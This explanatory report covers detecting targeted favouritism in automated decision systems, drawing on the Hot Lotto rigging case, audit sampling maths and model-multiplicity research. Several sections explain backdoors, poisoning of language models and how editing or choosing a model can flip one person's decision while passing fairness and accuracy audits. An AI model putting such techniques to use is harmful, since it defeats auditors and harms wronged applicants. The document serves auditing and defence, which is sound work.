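# Detecting narrowly targeted favouritism in AI decision systems

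## What targeted favouritism is and where it can enter a decision system

Targeted favouritism is a deliberate, undisclosed change to a decision system that gives a few chosen people or organisations better outcomes than the approved rules would. A decision system includes everything between an application and its outcome: the input data, the model that scores them, the threshold, the surrounding rules, and the people who can overrule the result. Banks, public agencies, employers and hospitals use such systems to decide on loans, benefits, inspections, jobs and transplants. Because the change affects so few cases, nearly everyone still gets the right decision, and the usual accuracy and fairness statistics barely change.

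The pattern is older than machine learning. One of the best documented cases concerns a much simpler machine, a computer that draws lottery numbers.

### The Hot Lotto fraud

The Multi-State Lottery Association (MUSL), an Iowa body owned by several dozen American lotteries, ran a game called Hot Lotto. It also built random number generators, the computers that pick winning numbers, and sold them to its members. Eddie Tipton, MUSL's information security director, wrote their software.

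According to a New York Times article reprinted in Artful Living, the generators were supposed to work in two steps. A Geiger counter measured radiation in the surrounding air, and the computer turned the reading into a long number called the seed. A standard algorithm then turned the seed into lottery numbers. The algorithm always gives the same numbers for the same seed, so all the unpredictability has to come from the radiation, and Tipton's code replaced the radiation-based seed with a different one.

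Tipton's program rigged lottery draws very rarely. *Criminal Complaint* (Freymiller, 2016), the sworn statement behind Wisconsin's charges against him, listed three conditions. The draw had to fall on the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year (May 27, November 23 and December 29, except in leap years), on a Wednesday or Saturday, and after 8 p.m. When all three held, the program built its seeds from facts an insider could know, such as the range of numbers in the game, how many numbers the machine drew, and the machine's name. For the Iowa draw of December 29, 2010, this cut the possible results from 10,939,383 to a few hundred. Tipton would set a test computer to the date and time of a coming draw, run the program repeatedly, and write down the results. Before the first rigged draw, in Colorado in November 2005, he gave his brother a legal pad with about 35 sets of numbers on each sheet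 and told him to play them all.

On all other dates the machine worked properly. Wisconsin's game, Megabucks, held two draws a week, or 314 from December 29, 2007 to December 29, 2010, and four of them met the conditions.

The machines had passed the checks that lotteries relied on. MUSL routinely had outsiders verify the code of new machines before a lottery used them. This is a normal safeguard in gambling. In Ontario, for example, the regulator's standards, AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs*, require people outside the development team to certify reviews of the source code. Wisconsin also held regular security audits, and Tipton was present at a few of them.

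Sources disagree about when Tipton added the code, which determines whether the certifiers missed it or never had the chance to examine it. An Iowa investigator swore that someone installed it after a security firm had audited the machine, according to ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged with rigging*. NBC Chicago's *Lottery Insider's Brother Arrested in Jackpot-Fixing Scandal* gives the same account, citing court papers, and the security expert Bruce Schneier highlighted that detail in *Hacking Lottery Machines* (Schneier, 2016). But in the confession his plea deal required, Tipton said that he had inserted the code only once, and that machines containing it went out across the country after a testing laboratory had approved it.

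The physical evidence favours the investigators, at least on the main point. Consultants who examined Wisconsin's machines found that the installed file differed from the one MUSL had submitted for verification, so the verifiers had approved a different file. Freymiller gives no date for the swap, but she records a story from Robert Rhodes, Tipton's friend and co-defendant. Tipton told Rhodes that he had compiled the program on camera while an external auditor watched online, and had still managed to put in his own file, with the same size and the same checksum (a short number computed from a file's contents, used to detect changes). This account is second-hand, from a man who was negotiating with prosecutors, and Artful Living reports only that the code was too small to change the file's size much. A Wisconsin lottery employee also recalled that Tipton helped update the machines in late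 2007, shortly before the first rigged draw there, so he had a later opportunity. In every version except Tipton's own, the weak point was that the machine ran different software from what the reviewers had read.

Investigators uncovered the fraud by following the attempts to claim the prize, not by examining a machine. In December 2010 Tipton bought a ticket at a Des Moines convenience store and won a $16.5 million jackpot, in a game that MUSL employees could not legally play. Almost a year later, a Canadian lawyer phoned with the correct serial number but described clothes that did not match the store's video. Then a law firm presented the ticket on behalf of a trust whose beneficiary was a company in Belize, and refused to say who had bought it. The Iowa Lottery asked for an investigation. The breakthrough came in October 2014, when investigators released the video and several people independently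 recognised Tipton's voice, as the prosecutor Rob Sand recalled in A&E Crime + Investigation's *The Hot Lotto Scandal* (2022). One of them worked at the Maine Lottery, where Tipton had once spent a week conducting a security audit.

A jury convicted Tipton in July 2015, although the prosecution could not show how he had done it. The Iowa computers were out of service and their drives had been wiped. Sand had suggested that Tipton used a thumb drive to install self-deleting software six weeks before the draw, but Tipton later contradicted this. After the trial, a caller asked whether investigators knew that Tipton's brother had also won a lottery. The investigators loaded about 45,000 winning tickets from a decade of draws into spreadsheets and looked for matches with Tipton's phone records and Facebook friends. One match was Rhodes, who had collected $783,257.72 from the Wisconsin draw of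 December 29, 2007.

Wisconsin had put its three old generators into locked storage without wiping them. Freymiller credits the examination to Delahanty Consulting, working with SeNet International; Sand credits a specialist named Sean McLinden. The consultants found the altered file, identified the four past Megabucks draws that met its conditions, and re-created those draws on the original machines. All four matched the real results, including the six numbers that Rhodes had played.

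Tipton pleaded guilty in June 2017, as South China Morning Post's *Man who wrote computer code for lotteries in the US enters guilty* (2017) reported, and received a sentence of up to 25 years. Sand put the face value of the winning tickets at over $20 million, of which the lotteries paid out between $2 million and $3 million. The slow discovery also hurt the prosecution. According to Justia's summary of *State v. Tipton* (2017), the Iowa Supreme Court threw out the tampering charge from the first trial because the state brought it too late and had not shown enough diligence to earn an extension.

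### The definition and its boundaries

Tipton's scheme has all the features that define targeted favouritism. He acted deliberately and hid the change from the lotteries and their auditors. The change benefited a few friends and relatives, and it broke the approved rules, which required random draws.

A favoured party is a person or organisation that benefits from the tampering (researchers who study language models often say "principal"). The operator is the organisation that runs the decision system and answers for its outcomes. In the lottery case the operators were victims, but an operator's own management can also order the favour. Its staff then know about the change, but it still counts as undisclosed if it is unknown to the people entitled to know, such as regulators, auditors or the board that approved the rules.

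"A few" beneficiaries means any number too small to shift any figure the operator watches, provided that someone chose them individually, by name, account or company.

This makes targeted favouritism a narrow case of a wider problem. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. They focus on the most advanced general-purpose models and divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They argue that sabotage is fairly easy to catch because performance tests reveal it. Favouritism is a form of subversion, but unlike in most of their examples, the culprit may not need to tamper with the model at all.

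Targeted favouritism differs from group bias. A model that approves men more often than equally creditworthy women affects thousands of people, usually without anyone intending it, and comparing approval rates by group reveals the gap. The parties who benefit from targeted favouritism may have nothing in common except a connection to the person who tampered with the system.

Honest error is harder to separate from favouritism, because a single wrong approval looks the same whether a clerk mistyped an income or changed it for a cousin. The difference is intent, which mostly becomes visible through repetition, since honest errors don't cluster around a clerk's friends and relatives. When Tommy Tipton won the lottery in Colorado, an FBI agent interviewed him about the cash, accepted his explanation and closed the case. A single win in a family can be put down to luck, and Tommy's became evidence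 only when investigators could compare it with the wins of Eddie Tipton's friends.

Operators also make exceptions openly. A lender might have a written policy of offering its own employees easier terms, or of letting branch managers approve loans to flood victims who would otherwise be refused. People may dislike these rules, but following them is not tampering. An exception becomes favouritism when a manager grants it for a purpose the policy does not cover and hides the reason.

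Finally, applicants manipulate their own inputs. Someone who inflates their income on a loan form is deceiving a system that otherwise works as approved, and the lender has ordinary fraud checks for that. The case is different if an insider helps, for example by marking the false income as verified.

Favouritism can last so long partly because it produces hardly any complaints. In the *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand* (2017), filed in the Iowa District Court for Polk County, the player Dale Culler sued MUSL over the rigged draws. Culler had spent $45 on tickets for the December 2010 game and estimated that hundreds of thousands of players had suffered losses. Each loss was small, and no player could have noticed it at the time. An applicant turned down by a bank is in much the same position, because the refusal letter doesn't show that a worse applicant was accepted.

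### A lender with twelve favoured applicants

It helps to have one case with round numbers. The following lender is invented, as are all its figures.

The lender receives 1,000,000 loan applications a year and approves 600,000 of them. A model trained on past loans gives each applicant a score. Applicants who score at or above a threshold get the loan, but a small team can override the result in either direction. The lender should have declined 12 of the 600,000 under its approved rules. These 12 are favoured parties whose approvals somebody arranged. Every other applicant gets the decision that the rules require.

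The twelve improper approvals amount to one in every 50,000. An auditor who pulled 1,000 approved files at random would have about a 2% chance of drawing even one of them, and would still have to notice that something was wrong with it.

### The stages where someone could tamper

The twelve approvals could come about at any of six stages. The outcome for the applicants is the same in each case, but different people have the opportunity to cause the approvals at each stage, and doing so leaves different evidence.

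**Input records.** Loan officers, data-entry staff, database administrators and outside data suppliers can all change the records the model receives, for example by raising an applicant's income or deleting a missed payment. The model then scores the false record correctly, so examining the model will not reveal the change. Investigators can instead look for a mismatch between the lender's record and the original, such as a payslip or a credit bureau's file, and check the edit history if the database keeps one. If the original is also false, for example because an employer colluded, the lender's own systems may contain no trace of the fraud.

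**Training data.** A credit model learns its scoring from past loans and whether borrowers repaid them. The people who collect, clean or label this data can influence what the model learns, and so can outsiders if some of the data come from public sources. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route for attacks on large models. They point out that security tools can flag a change in ordinary code, whereas the effect of poisoned data becomes part of the model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious sign there. They cite Anthropic researchers who needed just 250 malicious documents to corrupt language models of very different sizes. Credit models are different from language models, so that figure may not apply to them. The best evidence of poisoning is in the dataset itself, provided that the lender kept the exact version it used and a record of where each part came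 from.

**The model.** Data scientists, the vendor, and anyone else with write access to the lender's model storage could replace or alter the approved model. Tipton tampered at roughly this point. The change might be a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular trigger, as the generators' behaviour appeared only on certain evenings. If the change came after approval, the running model will differ from the approved one, and a good cryptographic fingerprint will expose the difference. If it came before approval, the fingerprints will match because the reviewers approved the tampered model. The evidence then has to come from development records that show who changed what and who reviewed the change.

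**Threshold and settings.** Engineers and risk managers can usually adjust the cut-off score without touching the model. Lowering it for one branch or one loan product for an afternoon would be enough to favour twelve people. Afterwards the settings look normal again, but the change history remains, along with a few approvals with scores below the official threshold. These approvals stand out quite clearly if the lender stored each score with the settings in force at the time.

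**Exception lists.** Many systems keep lists of customers who skip a check, often for good reasons, such as a person whom the fraud filter keeps confusing with someone else. An administrator can add a name in seconds. Inspection systems have a similar weak point, and corrupt customs officers in Rotterdam used their positions to get chosen containers past inspection. The evidence of an improper exception is the entry itself, the account that created it and the missing authorisation. Unless the operator logs deletions, this evidence disappears when the entry is deleted.

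**Human override.** Loan officers and their managers can approve an applicant whom the model rejected. This needs no technical skill and tends to leave the clearest record, with a user name, a time and a stated reason. But twelve corrupt overrides may be hidden among thousands of legitimate ones, and "additional documents reviewed" is a plausible reason for nearly all of them. The useful signal is a connection between the officer and the applicant, which the lender's decision records probably won't contain.

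All of these traces depend on records that the culprit cannot rewrite. MUSL had one man write the software, handle network security and review the security of lottery games in nearly three dozen states. In August 2015, soon after the conviction, the Iowa Lottery's security chief recommended suspending four games because an audit had found a lack of security protocols and oversight at the contractor that picked the numbers. Fox Business' *Memo* reported that the lottery kept selling them.

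### What an auditor may see

An auditor's access to the system determines which of these traces they can look for. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish black-box checks, in which the examiner only observes what a model does, from white-box checks, in which the examiner also analyses its internals. A finer division is useful for decision systems, and the lottery case has an equivalent for each level.

| What the auditor sees | What the auditor can do | Equivalent in the lottery case |
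|---|---|---|
| Documents | Read the approved rules, test reports and certificates | The verification of the submitted software |
| Answers to queries | Submit test cases and observe the outcomes | Trial draws on a generator |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Analyse the model and compare it with the approved version | The altered file on Wisconsin's machines |
| Training data and code | Check how the developers produced the model | The source code and the session in which Tipton compiled it |
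| Production logs | Examine real decisions and recompute them | The dates and results of past draws, and the list of winners |

A review of documents alone would have cleared Tipton's machines. Testing could have exposed the rigging, but only with a generator's clock set to one of the trigger evenings. If a tester had done that and run 1,000 trial draws for the Iowa game, the results would have repeated constantly, because only a few hundred were possible. With an honest generator, the chance of even one repeat in 1,000 draws is about 4%. Tipton used much the same procedure to find his numbers. On any other date, the generator would have looked honest however many draws the tester ran. A tester could try all 366 calendar dates, but the trigger in an AI system could be almost any detail of an application.

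A higher level of access does not always include the ones below it. An auditor with the lender's production logs but no access to the model could still find an approval below the threshold or an odd override. But an auditor with the complete model weights could not tell from them whether the lender used that model on the day in question. Wisconsin's investigators had both the machine that made the draws and the results, so they could link the two. If the twelve approvals had come from a manager's override, the lender's auditor, with only the approved model and unlimited queries, would find nothing wrong.

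## Why accuracy and fairness metrics do not move

Operators mostly monitor their decision systems with aggregate metrics, which are averages over many decisions, such as accuracy or the approval rate for each group. Twelve improper decisions among a million barely change an average. The invented lender's figures show how small the change is, and how many decisions an auditor would have to check at random to find one of the twelve.

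### Approval rate and accuracy

The lender approved 600,000 of 1,000,000 applications, or 60%. Under its own rules it would have approved 599,988, or 59.9988%. The twelve favours raised the approval rate by 0.0012 percentage points.

Suppose an auditor estimates the approval rate from a random test sample of 10,000 applications. The estimate will differ from the true rate by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a rate p and a sample of n applications, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.24/10,000), or about 0.49 percentage points. That is roughly 400 times the shift the auditor would be looking for. Reducing the standard error to the size of the shift would take a sample of about 1.7 billion applications.

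The lender can avoid sampling error by counting every decision it made. It then knows that the approval rate was exactly 60%, but not that it should have been 59.9988%. It could compare the rate with earlier years, but a recession or a new advertising campaign can easily move an approval rate by a whole percentage point.

Accuracy is no more sensitive. A lender usually measures it by comparing the model's predictions with what borrowers did in past cases held back from training. A random test set of 10,000 has an 89% chance of containing none of the twelve favoured applicants. If it contains one, a wrong prediction for that applicant lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. If that applicant repays the loan, the approval counts as correct, even though it broke the rules.

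Someone who tampers with the model itself can also keep its score steady. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) edited models to reverse the decision about one person while keeping measured performance within 1% of the original. They note that the reported score need not change at all if that person is not in the test set.

### Group fairness metrics

The simplest fairness metric is demographic parity, which requires a system to approve different groups at the same rate. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) defines the demographic parity gap as one group's rate of favourable decisions minus the other's. A system passes if the gap is within a tolerance the auditor chooses. The impact ratio is the least favoured group's rate divided by the most favoured group's.

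Suppose the lender approved 54% of a group of 200,000 applicants and 61.5% of the other 800,000. The gap is 7.5 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.54/0.615, or 0.8780. Twelve extra approvals in the smaller group would raise its rate to 54.006% and the ratio to 0.8781. Twelve in the larger group would leave the ratio at 0.8780. An auditor who estimated the ratio from 10,000 applications would face a standard error of about 0.02, roughly 200 times the change from 0.8780 to 0.8781. Favours to members of the smaller group would also make the lender look very slightly fairer, because that group is approved less often.

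Equalised odds is a stricter metric. It requires groups to have equal approval rates among applicants who would repay, and separately among applicants who would not. A lender can then approve two groups at different overall rates if they differ in how often they repay. Each improper approval changes these rates slightly more than the overall rate, because they are calculated over fewer people. If 50,000 people in the smaller group would default, and all twelve favoured applicants are among them, that group's rate of mistaken approvals rises by 0.024 percentage points. This is four times the effect on the group's overall approval rate, but still far too small to notice. The lender also can't calculate the rate exactly, because it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

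Both metrics compare groups that the lender has recorded, and the lender does not record which applicants are connected to the culprit. Dividing applicants further by age or region helps only if the favoured parties are concentrated in one of the resulting groups.

### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 makes the impact ratio a legal requirement for automated employment decision tools, meaning software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has done a bias audit of it within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratio. The *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York gives an example in which a tool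 selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.979.

For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. This version is even less sensitive to favouritism, because raising a candidate from just above the median to first place would not change the figures.

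The audit can also leave out the decisions where favouritism occurs. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) explains in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that an audit may pool data from several employers, which dilutes the effect of favouritism at any one of them. If there is too little historical data, the auditor may use test data, which need not include any of the employer's real applicants. The calculations also omit people whose sex or race is unknown, 250 of them in the city's example. The audit covers only the tool, so it would not detect a manager who hires a friend at the final interview. Local Law 144 itself doesn't require the employer to act on the results, although anti-discrimination laws might.

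These audits can also miss the group bias they are meant to detect. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. Pooling employers' data could be one cause, since DCWP doesn't require the employers in a pool to have used the tool for the same type of job.

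The rules are still in place. The city's page for DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* lists them as adopted, with an effective date of July 5, 2023. But according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller examined the department's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department had relied on complaints to find violations, but favouritism produces hardly any complaints.

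The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It has also become more aggressive in general under Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement should produce more and better audits, but it would not make an impact ratio more sensitive to how twelve people are treated.

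### When an aggregate does move

Each decision changes an average more when the average covers fewer people. In the city's example with 2,571 candidates, selecting 12 more women would put women slightly ahead of men. The smallest categories are even more sensitive. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, an impact ratio of 0.789, and one more selection would raise the ratio to 0.902.

The figures for such small categories also change a lot by chance, so an auditor who saw the jump could not tell a favour from an ordinary hire. The auditor may also exclude any category with less than 2% of the data from the impact ratio calculations, and the Native American women in this example fall below that threshold. The published summary must still give the number of applicants and the selection rate for an excluded category, and the reason for excluding it.

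Dividing a large population into small units has the same problem. Suppose each of the lender's loan officers handles 400 applications a year, and one of them arranged all 12 improper approvals. That officer's approval rate would be 3 percentage points too high, but the standard error for 400 applications is about 2.4 points. The lender would have 2,500 officers, and even if all were honest and received similar applicants, roughly 275 would be at least 3 points above average by chance. The figure might help an investigator who already suspected this officer, but it could hardly identify the officer on its own.

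Small samples are also easier for a dishonest operator to manipulate. Godinot and colleagues consider an operator that recognises an auditor's queries and changes some of its answers. With 400 queries divided evenly between two groups, each changed answer moves one group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so two changed answers can hide a gap that exceeds the tolerance by one point. They propose making the operator answer a much larger set of queries without learning which ones the auditor will use. The operator then has to falsify many more answers to hide the same gap, so the falsification is easier to detect. This protects the measurement of group rates, but even unfalsified rates would not reveal twelve favours.

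In a large population, it takes many beneficiaries to produce a visible change. It would take about 9,800 improper approvals in the full million to raise the lender's approval rate in a test sample of 10,000 by two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Tampering on that scale is no longer narrowly targeted, and ordinary monitoring has a reasonable chance of detecting it.

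Weighting each decision by the money involved can help far more if the favours are large. Suppose the lender's 600,000 loans total $6 billion, and the 12 favoured parties received $5 million each. They hold 0.002% of the loans but 1% of the money. If they all default, the share of loans in default hardly changes, while the share of money in default rises by one percentage point. Twelve loans of ordinary size would not stand out. A job, a transplant or a skipped inspection may have no sum of money to use as a weight.

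### Checking decisions at random

An auditor can also re-examine individual decisions against the approved rules. This avoids the problem with averages, because a single improper approval is a finding in itself, but it is difficult to draw one in a sample.

Suppose the auditor picks 5,000 of the million decisions at random. The sample has a 99.5% chance of missing any one favoured applicant, so the chance of missing all twelve is about 0.995¹², or 94.2%. This leaves a 5.8% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95%, the auditor would have to check a share f of all decisions such that (1 − f)¹² = 0.05, which gives f = 22.1%, or about 221,000 decisions.

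The workload depends heavily on how many improper decisions there are:

| Improper decisions among 1,000,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950,000 |
| 12 | 221,000 |
| 100 | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 300 |

Financial auditors use the same calculation in discovery sampling, a method for finding problems, such as forged invoices, that should be very rare but are serious enough that a single example calls for an investigation. The auditor chooses an unacceptable error rate and a confidence level, then works out how many records to draw. For a rate of 1% and 95% confidence, this is about 300, as in the last row of the table. If the sample contains a forgery, the auditor stops sampling and investigates. If it contains none, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

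Finding no errors in a sample puts an upper limit on the likely number of errors overall. That limit is useful for checking a company's invoices in general, but it is weak evidence about targeted favouritism. If a lender's auditor checks 5,000 of a million decisions and finds nothing wrong, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 600 of the million are improper. In this example the actual number is twelve, far too few for the check to rule out.

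The estimate of 221,000 checks assumes that the auditor recognises every improper approval on opening the file, which is optimistic when the file contains a plausible excuse. Godinot and colleagues allow for missed cases in a related problem, catching an operator that changes its answers. Their formula for the probability of detection is 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ, where m is the number of altered answers among n, k is the number of checks, and q is the chance that a check works. For the lender, q can stand for the chance that a reviewer who opens a favoured applicant's file notices something wrong. The formula treats every check as a fresh draw from all the files, so it overstates the number of checks needed when the sample is large. With q = 1, it gives about 250,000 instead of 221,000. If each file is checked at most once and reviewers recognise half of the improper approvals they open, the 221,000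 checks become about 442,000. If they recognise only one in five, even a review of all million files has just a 93% chance of finding at least one improper approval.

Auditors can also sample individual dollars at random, rather than loans, and examine the loan each dollar belongs to. A $5 million loan is then 500 times as likely to come up as a $10,000 one. The twelve large loans above held 1% of the money, so 300 draws would have a 95% chance of landing on at least one of them.

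### What narrowing the search gains

The auditor can exclude the 400,000 refusals before sampling, because the lender's favoured parties were all approved. A sample of 5,000 from the 600,000 approvals has a 9.6% chance of including at least one of the twelve favoured parties. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 133,000 checks.

With twelve improper decisions to find, the share to check stays at about 22.1% however many decisions there are, so a smaller set needs proportionally fewer checks. If a screen, such as a search for approvals below the official threshold, isolates 2,000 decisions that include all twelve, 442 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A small team could do that in a few weeks.

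The search then depends on how many of the twelve the screen captures. If it captures only six, the auditor needs about 785 checks among the same 2,000 decisions. If it captures none, because the culprit raised the applicants' incomes and their scores were all above the threshold, the auditor could examine all 2,000 and find nothing. A clean result from a narrowed search therefore applies only to the kinds of tampering the screen could have picked up.

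Even a successful search would probably not find all twelve. On average, 442 checks would find two or three, and the auditor would have to trace the others through their connections to those people, much as the Hot Lotto investigators went from one disputed ticket to Tipton's phone records and Facebook friends.

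## Changing one person's decision by editing or choosing the model

An auditor who re-examines loan files often judges each decision against the model itself, because the approved rule is to lend to anyone the model scores at or above the threshold. Someone who edits or chooses the model can therefore get a particular applicant approved without breaking that rule. The file will contain no false income or odd override, and the auditor will get the same score by running the model again.

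The culprit can do this because the same training data can usually produce many models that perform about equally well but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

### Equally good models that disagree

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates the problem with 100 people. In a loan version of the example, each applicant has two yes-or-no features, and 25 applicants have each of the four possible combinations. Applicants with exactly one of the features repay, and the rest default. A linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, cannot get all four combinations right. The best possible accuracy is 75%, and four models reach it, each wrong about a different 25 applicants. Any two of these models disagree about 50 applicants. For every applicant, at least one of the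 four approves the loan and at least one refuses it.

With real data, choosing the model can usually change fewer people's decisions than this. In COMPAS, a dataset of Florida defendants that researchers use to predict rearrest, Marx and colleagues found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one reversed its predictions for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model within that 1% range was chosen.

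Models are near-equal if their measured performance differs by less than a chosen tolerance. Together they form what is technically called a Rashomon set. They arise from ordinary decisions, such as which past loans to train on, which features to include, and which random seed to use. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, ask why a refused applicant should accept the result if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. They also note that choosing a model on accuracy alone could mask intentional discrimination. Such a choice could also mask a favour to a particular applicant.

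The disagreement is sometimes smaller. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will return to prison. They built 78 near-equal models as possible replacements. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78. Most disagreements were about people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo required their models to treat groups similarly and never to raise someone's risk score for progress in rehabilitation, which may have reduced the disagreement.

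### Why an edit can affect only one person

Chou and colleagues examined two ways a motivated developer could use this freedom. In what they call hard manipulation, the developer trains a model normally and then edits its internal numbers. In soft manipulation, the developer trains many models by defensible methods and keeps one that gives the desired decision.

A toy lender with three applicants shows how an edit works. Each applicant has two of three features, each feature has a weight, and an applicant's score is the sum of the weights of their features. The lender approves applicants who score 5 or more.

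| Applicant | Features | Score with weights 2, 1, 4 | Score with weights 3, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 and 2 | 3 (refused) | 5 (approved) |
| Ben | 2 and 3 | 5 (approved) | 5 (approved) |
| Cara | 1 and 3 | 6 (approved) | 6 (approved) |

The edit adds 1 to the first two weights and subtracts 1 from the third. This raises Ana's score by 2 and leaves Ben's and Cara's unchanged, because each of them gains 1 and loses 1.

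The theorem of Chou and colleagues generalises this to models of the form f(x) = ψ(θᵀφ(x)). Here φ(x) is the list of numbers the model computes from an applicant's data, which for Ana is (1, 1, 0), and θ is the list of weights. The strictly increasing function ψ turns the weighted total into a prediction, such as a probability. Many flexible models fit this form, including neural networks and large collections of decision trees.

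Each person in the data used to measure the model's performance has a list φ(x), and some people may have identical lists. If none of the distinct lists is a weighted sum of the others, changing θ alone can move any one person's prediction to any value that ψ can produce, without changing the prediction of anyone in those data who has a different list. If some distinct list is a weighted sum of the others, at least one person's prediction can't be changed without also changing the prediction of someone with a different list.

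The proof constructs a change d to the weights that moves the target's total by Δ and leaves everyone else's unchanged. If the target's φ(x) is not a weighted sum of the others, it has a nonzero part w at right angles to all of them, and d = Δw/‖w‖² is such a change. For Ana, with Δ = 2, this formula gives (+1, +1, −1), the edit in the table.

This requirement is called the rank condition because the matrix with one row per distinct φ(x) must have full row rank. It fails whenever there are more distinct applicants than weights. Suppose Dan joins the toy lender with all three features. His score is always half the sum of the other three scores, so raising Ana's by 2 while leaving Ben's and Cara's alone must raise Dan's from 7 to 8. Only Ana's decision changes, because Dan was already above the threshold, but the edit now also shows up in his score.

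It is therefore much harder to change one person's decision by editing a simple scorecard than by editing a large model. RisCanvi is a logistic regression with 43 features, so it has far too few weights to meet the condition for thousands of inmates. The theorem also does not cover people outside the data used for measurement. An edit could shift the scores of later applicants, and it might miss its target if the favoured party applies with an income the culprit did not expect.

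### Direct edits on four datasets

Chou and colleagues tested edits on COMPAS and three other public datasets. HELOC covers about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit, and German credit covers 1,000 applicants at a German bank. Adult contains 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns over $50,000.

They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, coded as 0 or 1. A lower score is better. An edited model had to stay within 1% of the Brier score of a reference model they had tuned in the standard way.

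One person has little effect on an average such as the Brier score. Suppose the reference score is 0.2, so the tolerance is 0.002, and an edit raises one applicant's predicted repayment probability from 0.4 to 0.6. If the applicant defaults, the squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.36, which adds 0.0001 to the Brier score averaged over the 2,000 HELOC applicants used for validation. If the applicant repays, the edit improves the score.

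A suitable edit existed to reverse the decision for all but one of the 13,023 people in the four validation sets. The exception, a person in Adult, did not meet the rank condition. Without exceeding the tolerance, Chou and colleagues could also push the prediction to 0.9 or 0.1 for 99.9% of people in HELOC and Adult and 91% in COMPAS, but only 30% in German credit, because its validation set had just 200 people.

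These results come with two qualifications. In COMPAS, many defendants had identical inputs as far as the model was concerned. About 4,200 people fell into 2,164 groups, and predictions within each group always changed together, so reversing one defendant's decision often meant reversing someone else's. The models were also very large. A decision tree sorts each person into one of its leaves, and the leaf values act as the weights. The COMPAS model had 24,000 trees and 616,100 leaves for a dataset of 5,278 defendants. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that a file this large could look implausible to an auditor.

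### Choosing among honestly trained models

A developer can change a person's decision by choosing a different model, without editing one. To represent an honest developer, Chou and colleagues took the model with the best Brier score from a search over several model types, settings and ways of preparing the data. To represent a manipulator, they ran a much larger search, with 2,398 to 2,782 trained models per dataset. They then calculated reach, the percentage of people in the test set whose decision was reversed by at least one near-equal model.

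| Dataset | Reach at 0.1% tolerance | Reach at 1% | Reach at 1% with several metrics | Reach at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| COMPAS | 25.4% | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Adult | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| German credit | 41.5% | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

The column for several metrics adds checks on how well a model ranks people, whether its probabilities match actual frequencies and, where the data record protected groups, the impact ratio. These checks reduced the reach at 1% by between a quarter and two-fifths.

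The table somewhat overstates what a culprit could achieve. Reach counts reversals in both directions, including refusals of people the reference model approved. It also allows a different model for each person, whereas the invented lender's culprit would need one model that approved all twelve favoured parties. The HELOC search produced only 56 models within 1%, so unless all twelve were close to the threshold, the culprit would probably have to search for much longer. In *X Hacking*, Sharma, Redyuk and colleagues (2024) studied a similar search, for accurate models that make a chosen feature look unimportant, and warned that standard automated tools might not find one in a reasonable time.

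A better score also doesn't guarantee a better decision if people review each case. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The researchers trained two similarly accurate models, which put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to get in when the officers saw the more favourable score. But this university never used the score as a cut-off, and officers read every application. If a lender automatically approves everyone above a threshold, moving an applicant's score across that threshold changes the decision.

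### Which access exposes which manipulation

Chou and colleagues compared what auditors could detect at four levels of access, each of which includes the ones above it.

| What the auditor receives | Direct edit | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Answers to test queries | Passes | Passes |
| Training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| A model search plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

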